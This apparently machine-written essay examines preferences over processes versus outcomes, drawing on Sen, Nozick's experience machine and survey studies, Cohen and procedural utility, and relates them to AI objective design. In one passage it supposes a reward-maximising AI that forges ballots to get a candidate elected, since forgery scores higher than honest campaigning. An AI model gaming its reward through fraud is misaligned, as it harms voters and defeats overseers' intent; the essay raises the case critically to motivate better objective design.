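# Preferences over Processes and Preferences over Outcomes in AI Objective Design

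## Outcomes, processes and the causal mechanisms between them

A process preference is a preference about how an outcome comes about, held for its own sake and not only for its effects. Most people have some. They want votes to decide elections, and they want to choose their own careers even when someone else would choose better. Philosophers have long argued over whether such preferences make sense, and economists have tried to measure them. Designers of AI systems now face a practical version of the problem. A system that acts for people needs an objective, and an objective that ranks only results gives the same score to honest and dishonest ways of reaching the same result.

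Two towns each elect a mayor. In both, 5,200 people vote for Ana and 4,800 for Boris, and Ana takes office. In the first town, officials count the ballots. In the second, a clerk burns them unread and announces a tally made up the week before, which happens to be correct. Ana governs with the same official vote count in both towns, and if nobody finds out what the clerk did, the towns may go on identically for years. Most people would still say that something went badly wrong in the second town.

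Austria had a less stark version of this in 2016. Alexander Van der Bellen won the presidential run-off in May with 50.3%, about 30,000 votes ahead of Norbert Hofer. The Constitutional Court then found that in 14 constituencies unauthorised people had opened postal ballots, or officials had opened them too early. The breaches concerned some 77,000 votes. There was no proof that anyone had manipulated the count, as DW reported in *Austria's presidential election annulled* (2016), but the court annulled the election, in line with its long practice of not speculating about whether a breach had led to fraud. Van der Bellen won the repeat election in December with 53.8%.

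### States, histories and outcomes

A *state* is a complete description of the relevant world at one moment, including who holds office, what is in the ballot boxes and what the clerk remembers. A *history*, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions over time. An *outcome* is the result of a course of action, described without reference to how it was reached. For example, "Ana is mayor" is an outcome. It leaves out much of the final state, which in the second town also includes a heap of ash.

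The economist Amartya Sen, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), gave economics its standard terms for this contrast. A *culmination outcome* is the bare result. A *comprehensive outcome* is the result together with the process that led to it, including who did the choosing. Sen's example is a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host insisted on it, but will not rush over and take it, and so sits down somewhere worse. Looking only at who ends up in which chair, the guest seems confused, since they prefer the good chair and then turn it down. The confusion goes away once each option is a pair of a chair and a chooser:

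(good chair, host chooses) ≻ (plain chair, guest chooses) ≻ (good chair, guest chooses)

where ≻ means "is preferred to". This is a perfectly consistent ranking, and the guest takes the best option open to them under it. Caring about processes is therefore compatible with maximising something. It does upset some of the regularities that economists usually expect of a maximiser. Suppose the party has two equally good armchairs and a stool, and the guest happily takes an armchair. Remove the other armchair, which the guest had not wanted anyway, and the guest now takes the stool, because taking the last armchair would be rude. Standard models rule this out: dropping a rejected option should not change the choice. Sen concluded that such models need significant modification.

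There is some dispute about how much modification is needed. Building on Sen, *Valuing Processes* (2007) extended the formal theory of preference to cover processes and showed that one central requirement, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, can still hold, but only under certain separability conditions. Roughly, the axiom forbids choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another when both were available each time. In its ordinary sense, separability means that the ranking of one component does not depend on the other. The garden-party guest is a counterexample, since their ranking of the chairs depends on who chooses.

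Moving to comprehensive outcomes creates two problems. If any detail of the process may enter the description of an option, then any behaviour can count as maximising something, and the theory no longer rules anything out. The word "outcome" also becomes ambiguous. Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, traced a long-running confusion in ethics to this ambiguity. Scholars disagree about whether Sen's capability approach, which judges people's lives partly by what they are free to do and be, is a form of consequentialism. On one common definition, a view is consequentialist if it takes only outcomes into account, and Qizilbash showed that the answer then depends on which kind of outcome one means. Someone on hunger strike and someone starving in a famine may be equally undernourished, but the capability approach treats them differently because only the hunger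 striker could have eaten. That fact belongs to the comprehensive outcome but not to the culmination outcome. "Outcome" without an adjective is best kept for the bare result, so that the word still contrasts with "process".

### Path, chooser and rule

People who say they care about "the process" can mean different things. One is the path taken to an outcome. Someone who rides a helicopter to a summit ends up in the same place as someone who walked there, but has not done what the walker did. Process in this sense does not depend on whose idea the climb was.

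People also have preferences about who decides. The garden-party guest has an unusual one, preferring not to be the chooser. More often, people want the decision for themselves or their community. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers an AI that understands human values perfectly and could pick society's research questions better than scientists and funders, who now pick most of them with little input from the people affected. The paper grants that such an AI is possible but objects to handing it the choice, because even a correct choice "would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about." This objection combines two arguments. The first is that the decision is the community's to make, even if someone else could predict it exactly. The second is that deliberation partly creates a community's values rather than just discovering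 them. If the second argument is right, it is less clear what it would mean for the AI to have the right answer beforehand. The argument from authority does not have this difficulty, and it is the purer example of a process preference.

The remaining possibility is the rule that links inputs to results. This is easy to confuse with the path, but a third town shows the difference. The clerk there keeps a box of forged ballots, to swap in only if Boris wins. Officials count the real ballots, Ana wins, and the forged ballots are never used. Every step in the count was honest. Yet the voters could not have elected Boris however they voted, and a citizen who learned about the forged ballots would have good reason to be angry.

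What the third town lacks is a working *causal mechanism*: the rule by which one thing depends on its direct causes. Researchers draw such dependences as a *causal graph*, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs to it from each of its direct causes. Shrink the electorate to three voters, with votes $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, and let $W$ be the winner. The graph has three arrows, one from each vote to $W$, and the mechanism for $W$ in an honest town is

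$$W = \text{majority}(V_1, V_2, V_3).$$

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. For example, making the second voter vote for Boris is usually written $do(V_2 = \text{Boris})$.

| Town | Votes cast | Winner | Winner after $do(V_2 = \text{Boris})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials count the ballots | Ana, Ana, Boris | Ana | Boris |
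| Clerk invents the tally | Ana, Ana, Boris | Ana | Ana |
| Forged ballots wait in a cupboard | Ana, Ana, Boris | Ana | Ana |

The votes and the winner are the same in every row, and only the last column separates the honest town from the other two. A mechanism is a fact about what would happen under changes that may never occur, which is why a record of what did happen can miss it. The graph also separates two ways of influencing an election. A campaigner who talks the second voter round changes the value of $V_2$ and leaves the counting rule as it was. The clerk changes the rule. (Whether the campaigner has damaged some other mechanism, such as the one by which voters make up their minds, is a further question, and a harder one.)

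### Valuing a process as a means

Someone can care about any of these things purely as a means. A person might want careful counting, for example, only because it tends to put the more popular candidate in office. We can test this by holding the result and all its later effects fixed and asking whether the person still cares how the votes were counted. Robert Nozick asks a similar question about a whole life with his experience machine, a thought experiment about perfectly simulated lives. Economists have a related concept, procedural utility, which is the well-being people get from the procedures they live and act under, apart from the results.

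The Austrian case does less well on this test than it first appears. The rules on postal ballots exist for their effect, which is to prevent manipulation. The Austrian Constitutional Court annuls an election only when the breaches concern enough votes to have possibly changed the result, so it would not have annulled an election won by half a million votes over the same 77,000 ballots. The court's president also defended the decision by its effect on public trust, according to DW. But the court did not try to establish whether the wrong man had won. It required assurance that the result depended on the votes in the way the law lays down. The case is therefore good evidence that institutions protect mechanisms without first checking the outcome, but rather weak evidence that anyone values those mechanisms for their own sake.

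The line between means and ends may not be perfectly sharp either. *Valuing Processes* describes a mixed case, "dependent non-instrumental" value, in which a process must serve some function to have value but gets that value from something else, such as what it symbolises. Voting could be an example. A ballot that influenced nothing would be an empty ritual, but a real ballot expresses respect for the voter, which has value beyond the government the ballot helps to elect.

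### The vocabulary of AI objectives

An AI system's *objective* is whatever its designers set it to achieve. A common way to make one precise is a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state and action. A *policy* is the system's rule for acting: for each state, which action to take, or with what probability. The standard setting for both is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

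$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose such a system has the job of getting Ana elected, with a reward of 1 if she takes office and 0 if she does not. An honest campaign succeeds 52% of the time and forgery 99% of the time. Ignoring discounting, the honest policy has an expected reward of 0.52 and the dishonest one 0.99, so the system forges. The mathematics also allows less crude rewards. Designers could subtract points for forging, or use a side-effect penalty, which takes reward away for changes to the environment that the task did not need. For today's language models, designers seldom write $R$ by hand and instead train on human ratings or automatic checks. But a rating that depends only on the result still doesn't penalize dishonest ways of achieving it.

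AI researchers also use "process" to mean the steps in an AI's reasoning, which trainers grade in process supervision instead of grading only the final answer. The research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that grading steps helps where outcomes take decades to arrive, and that it removes the incentive to game a measure of outcomes. Since 2025, published training recipes for reasoning models have mostly rewarded final answers that a program can check, and have used step graders in narrower roles such as ranking candidate solutions in mathematics. This work concerns how a model reasons and treats good steps as a means to good and safe results, and a model that reasons without error could still plan to rig an election.

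Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use "process alignment" in another sense, for whether a model weighs the facts of a case as a given organisation does. They estimate this by fitting the same regression to the decisions of both. On 600 loan applications, one model rated 5.5% of applicants good risks and another 68%, with nearly the same accuracy (52.5% and 48.3%), so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown how different their rules were. Copying the organisation's own rule would not clearly have been better, because the historical lending decisions gave about as much weight to an applicant's sex and marital status as to their housing.

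That last finding also bears on human process preferences, because many of them seem to have a common form. The voter wants the winner to keep depending on the ballots, and the community wants its research agenda to keep depending on its own deliberation, but neither has to name a favourite result. An AI built to preserve these dependences would not need to be told who ought to win, which is a considerable advantage because it is hard to specify what ought to happen. This approach is called *mechanism preservation*, and it means designing an AI's objective so that chosen causal mechanisms keep working as they did, whatever results they produce. However, the climber's wish to walk does not obviously fit this form, and the lender's old rule is a mechanism that few people would want an AI to protect. Should an AI treat many human preferences as demands to keep mechanisms intact, and if so, which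 mechanisms?

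## Philosophical reasons to value a process for its own sake

A climber who turns down the helicopter and a citizen who objects to the burnt ballots each prefer one history to another, even though both histories end in the same result. Many people share these preferences, but that does not make them reasonable. Philosophers who defend them have given quite different reasons, and one objection applies to all of these reasons. A critic can say that if walking up matters, then "on the summit, having walked" is simply a better outcome than "on the summit, having flown". The supposed process preference would then be an ordinary preference for an outcome, described in more detail. How serious this objection is depends on why someone thinks the process matters, so this section discusses the reasons first.

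### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that the person seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose their experiences in advance from a large library, and once inside they do not know they are in the tank. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

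The target was hedonism about well-being, the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how well someone's life goes. The argument has three steps:

1. If only the feel of experiences matters to how well a life goes, nobody has a self-interested reason to refuse the machine.
2. Setting aside their duties to others, the great majority of reasonable people would still refuse.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them in itself, and that they are right to care about it.

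It follows that something besides experience matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the third step has to be an inference to the best explanation, because a majority preference alone proves nothing. Most people also value wealth, for example, but it would not be a mistake to care less about it. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out the empirical criticisms of the second and third steps.

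Even if the argument succeeds, it supports process preferences less than its fame suggests. Someone in the tank who seems to write a novel produces no actual novel, so a person who simply wants the novel to exist can refuse the machine because of a preference about an outcome. Nozick also described a transformation machine, which would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. With both, the novel would exist and you would be as witty and brave as you liked. Nozick still found the machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". That objection expresses a process preference in the strict sense. Nozick gave the result machine only a few sentences, but it isolates this preference much better than the tank does.

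In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick added a case about order in time. Draw a person's happiness over a lifetime as a curve. Most people would prefer a rising curve to a falling one with the same area beneath it, and would give up some total happiness to get it. They seem to care about the history and not just its sum. (A rising life also ends happily, though, and it is hard to tell how much of the preference is for the ending.)

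### Reversing the choice

Nozick assumed that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) tested this assumption by reversing the choice. Students read that they had, by mistake, spent their lives so far in an experience machine. They could stay, with no memory of having been told, or go back to their real lives. One group was told nothing about those lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

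Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave some students Nozick's original scenario and others a revised version. In the revised version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, that nearly all the most enjoyable parts happened in the machine, and that he must now choose one to stay in. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, used an online survey that again asked people about their own lives. In one group's scenario, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

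| Study | Choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or return to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or return to an unspecified life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or return to riches in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Plug in, Nozick's scenario | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, students | Boris: machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 55% |
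| Rowland | Boris: both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, online | Plug in, family and friends remain outside | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, online | Plug in, family and friends already gone | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's explanation is that people dislike abandoning the life they have had so far. The best evidence is the Monaco group, in which half of the students stayed even though life outside offered both reality and riches. When a further version stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, and aversion to risk may together account for much of the reluctance to plug in.

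The groups were very small, and 12 students out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. Details of the sample are also scarce. The Chronicle of Higher Education described the students as having no previous exposure to philosophy, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as philosophy students. Rowland notes a design flaw as well, which is that reversing the choice moves the bias to the machine's side rather than removing it.

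Boris's half-and-half life was meant to remove status quo bias. In an earlier run in 2011, Weijers found that 75 of 124 students recommended the machine for a Boris who had already split his time, against 45 of 93 for a Boris who had not. That 12-point gap is the most direct measure of status quo bias in these studies, though it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also modest compared with the total shift of about 40 points between Nozick's scenario and the half-and-half one. Weijers attributed another 12 points to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing irrelevant factors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, for example that the machine might break down. Some of the stranger effect may also be due to attachment, since few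 people are attached to a stranger's life. On these figures, attachment to one's present life accounts for between 12 and 24 of the 40 points.

Basil Smith argued in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) that this attachment need not be a bias, because people who keep their present life are holding on to things of value, such as particular people and places. When Smith put the reversed choice to a broader public in two countries and stressed that they would have to start anew in reality, 71% stayed in the machine. The online survey fits this reading, as refusals fell from 58% to 32% once family and friends had gone. Nearly half of the refusals therefore seem to have depended on them. However, Weijers found in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) that respondents who called their relationships supportive and rewarding were more likely to accept the machine, with their other answers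 held constant. Weijers tested many variables without correcting for their number, so this may be chance.

In Rowland's survey, 73 of 81 respondents chose reality over the machine for Boris. Attachment to one's own life can't fully explain this preference, because respondents weren't choosing for themselves and Boris had spent equal time in both places. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. Critics reply that Rowland offered no box for "it makes no difference", and that even someone almost convinced of hedonism should choose reality when it means no loss of enjoyment, just in case it matters. Rowland had checked the first point by asking for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the lives were equally good, but the second point stands. Together, the surveys suggest that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, and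 that about half give it less weight than a large gain in enjoyment.

It is unclear how much of that weight belongs to doing things rather than to having them be real. In Weijers's 2011 scenarios, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the 2012 version they only felt as if they did. Support for the machine was 60% in the first case and 55% in the second, a difference well within chance for groups of this size. *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), provides slightly better evidence. Only 29% of their respondents accepted an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that provides pleasant experiences and 89% a pill that makes people function better. Most people seem willing to accept a great deal of help with living their lives. None of these studies included the result machine, which would have tested whether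 people mind being replaced.

### How a distribution came about

Nozick made a separate argument about property in the same 1974 book. If two people each have $10 but one of them stole it, they are not equally entitled to their money. On a *historical* principle of justice, a holding is just if its owner acquired it through just steps from a just starting point, or if someone has since corrected any injustice along the way. Under an *end-state* principle, justice depends on who has what. The two kinds of principle are not always easy to separate. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, argued that the real problem is with time-slice principles, which assess a distribution at a single moment, and that some patterned principles are not time-slice principles. For example, "Pay people in proportion to the hours they worked" describes a pattern, but you need to know some history to check it.

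Nozick's example against patterns involves Wilt Chamberlain, the basketball star. The argument, as Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, reconstruct it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Begin with whatever distribution you think is just, D1.
2. Over a season, fans willingly put 25 cents in a box for Chamberlain a million times. He is now $250,000 richer. Call the new distribution D2.
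3. Whatever arises from a just distribution by just steps is itself just.

So D2 is just, even though it breaks the pattern you chose. Nozick compared just steps to valid inferences, which yield true conclusions from true premises.

Critics have mostly attacked the third premise. Gordon Barnes objects that a long series of such transfers could produce extreme inequality and harm many people. G. A. Cohen had earlier pointed to third parties, including children not yet born, who never agreed to live with the power that Chamberlain's money gives him. Rodgers and Rodgers reply to Barnes that Nozick included a proviso meant to ensure that nobody else ends up worse off, and that he seems to have applied it to transfers as well as to first acquisitions. This clears Nozick of ignoring consequences, but a theory with the proviso is no longer purely historical, because whether people end up worse off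 is a question about results. Another hard case, from Pomona College lecture notes, is that some children may have much worse schools than others, which may be unjust even if no force or fraud caused it.

A weaker claim survives, which is that the justice of a distribution depends at least partly on how it arose. Suppose that Chamberlain picks pockets a million times, taking 25 cents each time. The holdings would be exactly those in D2, but hardly anyone would call them just. Rodgers and Rodgers observe that even a defender of redistribution already accepts more than one just distribution if they would tax Chamberlain but leave him part of his earnings. Only someone who would take back every cent can avoid this. Of all the theories here, Nozick's comes closest to mechanism preservation, because it fixes a rule of transfer and then mostly accepts the resulting distribution. Any such design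 will have to answer Barnes's worry about accumulated effects.

### Value that comes from a history

The idea that a thing's past could give it value for its own sake seemed contradictory to many philosophers, because they used "intrinsic value" both for what is worth wanting for its own sake and for value that a thing has purely in itself. Christine Korsgaard separated the two ideas in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983). Something has *final* value if it is worth valuing for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if it is worth valuing as a means. Its value is *intrinsic* if it comes from the thing's own nature, and *extrinsic* if it comes from the thing's relations to other things. Value can therefore be both final and extrinsic, so a thing's past could make it worth valuing for its own sake.

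Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Suppose a second pen is physically identical to Lincoln's. It is reasonable to value Lincoln's pen for its own sake in a way that it isn't reasonable to value the other. Since the pens are physically the same, the difference in value must come from their pasts. If that is right, a thing's history can give it final value.

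The weak point is the claim that people reasonably value Lincoln's pen for its own sake. A museum may want it because it draws visitors. But if a thief swapped it for another pen and only the curator found out, the crowds would stay the same, and most curators would still mind very much. Some people wouldn't care which pen it was, and nothing in Korsgaard's distinction could change their minds. The distinction shows that caring about a history for its own sake is coherent, but it doesn't settle which histories deserve it.

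The same distinction allows for the "dependent non-instrumental" value described in *Valuing Processes*. Voting, for example, can be valuable because it expresses respect, without being merely a means to respect.

### Games and achievement

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there, and the players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. A climber who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit also fits this definition.

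C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), asked what such players want. Some want to win. Others, whom Nguyen calls striving players, take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. The argument for them is short:

1. A striving player wants to be absorbed in a struggle to win.
2. Nobody can be absorbed in a struggle to win without, for the moment, wanting to win.
3. The player therefore adopts that goal for the sake of pursuing it, and can drop it when the game is over.

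This reverses the usual order of means and ends. Nguyen's best evidence that people can think this way is what he calls stupid games, such as Twister. The fun of Twister is in falling over, but falling is only funny if everybody is trying hard not to. Players miss the point if they fall on purpose or get upset about having fallen.

The argument shows that someone can care about a pursuit more than about its goal, but not that the pursuit matters for its own sake. If a player struggles only because struggling is enjoyable, the process is a means to pleasure, and a well-programmed experience machine would provide that pleasure just as well.

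Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. A helicopter passenger has therefore achieved nothing by standing on the summit. On this account the process is valuable, even when the product is trivial, because it exercises the will and the capacity to reason, and exercising these well is good in itself. Oddly, this seems to imply that making a task harder makes it better, so that a scientist developing a vaccine should do the calculations by hand. Bradford's account can handle this case, because people would die during the delay, and any value in the extra effort is tiny next to that. The account has more trouble with a gifted pianist who effortlessly plays a sonata that others find very difficult. It implies that the performance is hardly an achievement, although most listeners would call it a great one.

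Bradford's definition of achievement requires both competent causing and difficulty, and only the first fits the idea that the climber wants to keep a mechanism intact. Competent causing makes reaching the summit depend on the climber's own skill and effort. If someone built a staircase up the mountain, reaching the top would still depend on the climber's legs, but it would be much less difficult, and most of the achievement would be gone.

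### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen was a socialist, and in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) he defended a small-c conservatism about valuable things. Suppose that a college has a fine old library and a donor offers to replace it with a slightly better one. Cohen held that the college has a reason to decline:

1. The existing library is valuable.
2. To value something properly is to have a reason to keep that very thing, and not merely to keep up the amount of value in the world.
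3. Replacing it would destroy that thing, even though the amount of value would rise.

The reason is not absolute. A much better library could outweigh it, and Cohen was not asking anyone to conserve injustice.

Suppose the old library is worth 100, the new one would be worth 103, and destroying a valuable thing counts as a loss of 5. Cohen might have objected to this example, since he opposed treating value as a quantity to maximise. Keeping the old library gives 100, and replacing it gives 98. If the new library had been there first, keeping it would give 103, and replacing it with the old one would give 95. In either case, the college should keep the library it has. But if the new library were worth 120, replacing the old one would give 115, so the college should replace it.

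De Brigard's students show a similar pattern, which counts as a sign of bias under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. On Cohen's view, many of the students may be making no mistake if what they want to keep is valuable, as a friendship is. We can't tell from the surveys which reading is right. When Weijers removed everyone's family from the outside world, fewer people wanted to stay in it. This suggests that they were attached to people rather than to the status quo, but removing the family also changes the status quo.

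Cohen's view has the uncomfortable consequence that a developer who knocks down the library overnight and builds something nearly as good can then claim the same protection for the replacement, because protection begins when a thing exists. The view is also only loosely about processes. Cohen's reason to keep the old library applies even if the college follows a flawless procedure in voting to replace it, whereas someone who cares about that procedure may have to accept the loss.

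### A finer description of the outcome

A critic can always redescribe a valued process as part of the outcome. Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the process by design, and anyone can write the climber's walk or the fans' consent into the description of the result. But a critic who does this concedes the main point, that the bare result does not settle how good things are. To know whether Ana's victory was the better or worse kind, the critic still has to find out what happened to the ballots. The critic also has to choose which details to include. The clerk's tie is as much a part of the history as the ballots are, but nobody thinks it belongs in the description. Including the ballots and leaving out the tie requires a view about which processes matter, so the finer description cannot replace that view.

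The objection is strongest against the plain experience machine, because much of what the machine leaves out, such as a real novel and real friends, was already part of the outcome. Cohen's view is easy to restate as a ranking of histories with a penalty for destruction, as in the library example, although no ranking of libraries could reproduce it. In the case of Lincoln's pen, the critic can say that the value lies in the fact that this pen signed the Proclamation, not in the pen. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen considered this move in *A Distinction in Value* (2000), using a dress of Princess Diana's as their example, and replied that it gets the explanation backwards, because people care that the dress still exists only because they care about the dress.

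Striving players, who try to win for the sake of the struggle, have a practical reason to resist redescribing its value as an outcome. "Having struggled for two hours" can explain why an afternoon of chess was good, but it is a bad goal to pursue during the game. A player with that goal who sees a checkmate after forty minutes has a reason not to play it. Once both players start avoiding checkmates, the struggle ends because nobody is trying to win.

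Nozick's theory of justice, which judges holdings by how people acquired them, is hard to restate as a preference over outcomes. If honestly acquired holdings are simply a good feature of outcomes, then more of them is better, and someone should commit one theft to prevent five. Nozick's theory forbids that theft because its rules bind each person's own conduct. A critic can reply by including who steals, and when, in the description of the outcome, and philosophers have recast moral rules as utility functions in this way. But "outcome" then means little more than "anything that could matter to the choice".

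A more detailed record of events would also leave out whether a person's beliefs depend on the facts. In the 1989 text, Nozick wrote that people want a connection to reality, not merely true beliefs about it, and he tied this to his earlier idea that knowledge involves tracking the facts. Roughly, someone who tracks a fact would not believe it if it were false. Suppose the tank's programme happens to match the outside world for a whole year, so that the simulated friend laughs exactly when the real friend does. All of the person's beliefs about the friend's moods are true that year, but the person would still have seen a laugh if the real friend had frowned. The clerk's correct tally has the same defect, and only a description that includes the causal mechanism would capture it.

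## Procedural utility and how economists measure it

We can ask how much people would give up for a process they value, whether or not we count that process as part of the outcome. To study this, some economists compare the well-being of people who live or work under different procedures. Others run experiments in which participants can pay to make a decision themselves or to avoid making it.

### Well-being from procedures

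University staff are often unhappy about a decision on which nobody consulted them, even if they agree with it completely. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, used cases like this to argue that economists should take account of procedural utility, the well-being that procedures themselves provide. Their concept has three building blocks:

1. Utility means well-being, in the sense of pleasure, pain or satisfaction with life. Since the 1930s most economists have instead inferred utility from people's choices.
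2. Processes and institutions affect well-being directly, as well as through the results they produce.
3. They have this effect because people have a sense of self. The way an institution treats people tells them something about their standing and their abilities.

The third block draws on self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose that people have three innate psychological needs. *Autonomy* is the experience of organising one's own actions. *Relatedness* is feeling connected to others and being respected by one's group. *Competence* is feeling that one is capable and has some control over one's surroundings. A court hearing that lets a litigant speak may serve all three. The list limits what counts as procedural utility, which would otherwise include any like or dislike of a procedure. It also yields predictions, such as that taking part in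 democratic decisions should raise well-being and that working under a boss should lower it.

A critic can object here too that a source of well-being is just one more outcome. Frey and colleagues accept this if "outcome" covers everything people value, but they reply that economists use the word more narrowly. The outcomes in economic models are instrumental, and often they are simply sums of money. A critic can also object that the idea doesn't need its own name. Frey and colleagues respond by comparing it to transaction costs. These are costs like any others, and economists could always have allowed for them in principle, but naming them proved useful in explaining things. This modest defence makes the category's usefulness an empirical question, and it doesn't show that processes matter in some deeper way than other sources of well-being.

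Procedural utility also differs from a process preference because it consists of what a procedure makes people feel or think, so people who never learn how the procedure really worked lose none of it. Voters in the town with forged ballots in the cupboard would report the same satisfaction as voters in the honest town. Officials who hold a public consultation and throw away the replies unread may produce as much procedural utility as officials who read every word. Surveys of well-being therefore measure how much people benefit from believing that a procedure is good. To learn whether people also want the procedure to be real, researchers would have to ask something closer to Nozick's question about the machines.

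### Courts, shops and unwanted neighbours

In one of the most prominent studies that Frey and colleagues discuss, Allan Lind and others (1993) looked at real litigants in arbitration. Each case ended with a court-ordered award, which each party could accept or reject in favour of a trial. Whether litigants accepted depended partly on how the award compared with what they had asked for, as it would if only results mattered, but it depended much more on whether they thought the procedure was fair.

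An unfair hearing also gives a litigant a practical reason to go to trial. Someone who believes the arbitrator wasn't listening can reasonably expect to do better in front of a judge who listens. Economists can't use acceptance rates to distinguish this litigant from one who simply resents the treatment. The same problem arises with pay cuts, which employees resist less when managers explain the reasons thoroughly and sensitively. A good explanation shows respect, but employees also learn from it whether to expect another cut next year.

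Questionnaires about imaginary cases can at least fix what the respondent knows. In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels on the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% considered this unfair. On its own, the answer says little about procedures, because a higher price takes money from customers. The three economists themselves put it down to a sense that customers are entitled to the usual terms. Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne later asked about other ways of sharing out a good in short supply. In a separate survey, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and others asked 900 people how a society should decide where to put an unwanted facility. Frey and colleagues report both sets of answers:

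| Way of deciding | Who gets a scarce good | Where an unwanted facility goes |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 24% find it unfair | not asked |
| Local officials | 57% find it unfair | not asked |
| Price | 73% find it unfair | 20% accept it if residents name a payment, 4% if they must pay |
| Lottery | 14% find it fair | 32% accept it |
| Referendum | not asked | 39% accept it |
| Negotiation | not asked | 79% accept it |

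The lottery row is the most informative. A lottery need not charge customers anything extra, and it gives everyone the same chance, so people who objected to the price rise only because they would pay more should have preferred the lottery. Instead, it ranked last. People could also object to its outcome, since it may give the last shovel to someone who has no driveway to clear. For the unwanted facility, however, the lottery ranked above prices, so people don't seem to apply one ranking of procedures everywhere.

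Respondents who called a siting procedure acceptable were thinking of security, local influence and fairness. Frey and colleagues point out that ranking the procedures by fairness alone gives the same order, and conclude that people care about the procedure. But a village that can negotiate can also hold out for better terms, so some of the 79% may reflect hopes for a better deal. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked villagers about hosting an unwanted site, offering compensation reduced support. Frey and colleagues think the villagers saw the offer as a bribe and felt insulted. They also suggest that compensation works better if it addresses the specific harm, such as soundproofing for homes near an airport, although soundproofing changes the outcome as well as how the offer comes across.

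Alberto Alesina and Eliana La Ferrara found that Americans in states with more social mobility support redistribution less. Self-interest could explain this, since people who expect to become rich also expect to pay for it. But higher mobility went with lower support only among respondents who believed that everyone has an equal chance, and not among those who thought the process was biased. This fits the weaker claim that survived from Nozick's theory of property, that the justice of a distribution depends partly on how it arose. It doesn't quite rule out self-interest, because people who think the process is biased may expect it to hold them back.

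Frey and Benz tested the prediction about bosses with surveys that followed the same people over several years in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The self-employed were more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours, and employees of small firms were more satisfied than employees of large ones. Frey and colleagues concede that the surveys miss many features of a job, and that being one's own boss could count as an outcome because it removes restrictions. A self-employed plumber, for example, can take Tuesday afternoon off, and might value independence only for benefits like that.

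### Voting rights and life satisfaction in Switzerland

Switzerland offers what looks like a better comparison, because citizens and foreigners live under the same governments and only the citizens can vote. Frey and Stutzer (2001), in *Beyond Bentham*, used more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994 in which residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. The average was 8.2. Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can launch initiatives and referendums, and Frey and Stutzer scored these rights from 1 to 6. Their argument runs as follows:

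1. Stronger participation rights may lead to better government, which benefits citizens and foreigners alike.
2. Only citizens have the rights, so only citizens can get procedural utility from them.
3. If citizens are further ahead of foreigners in satisfaction where the rights are stronger, the difference is procedural utility.

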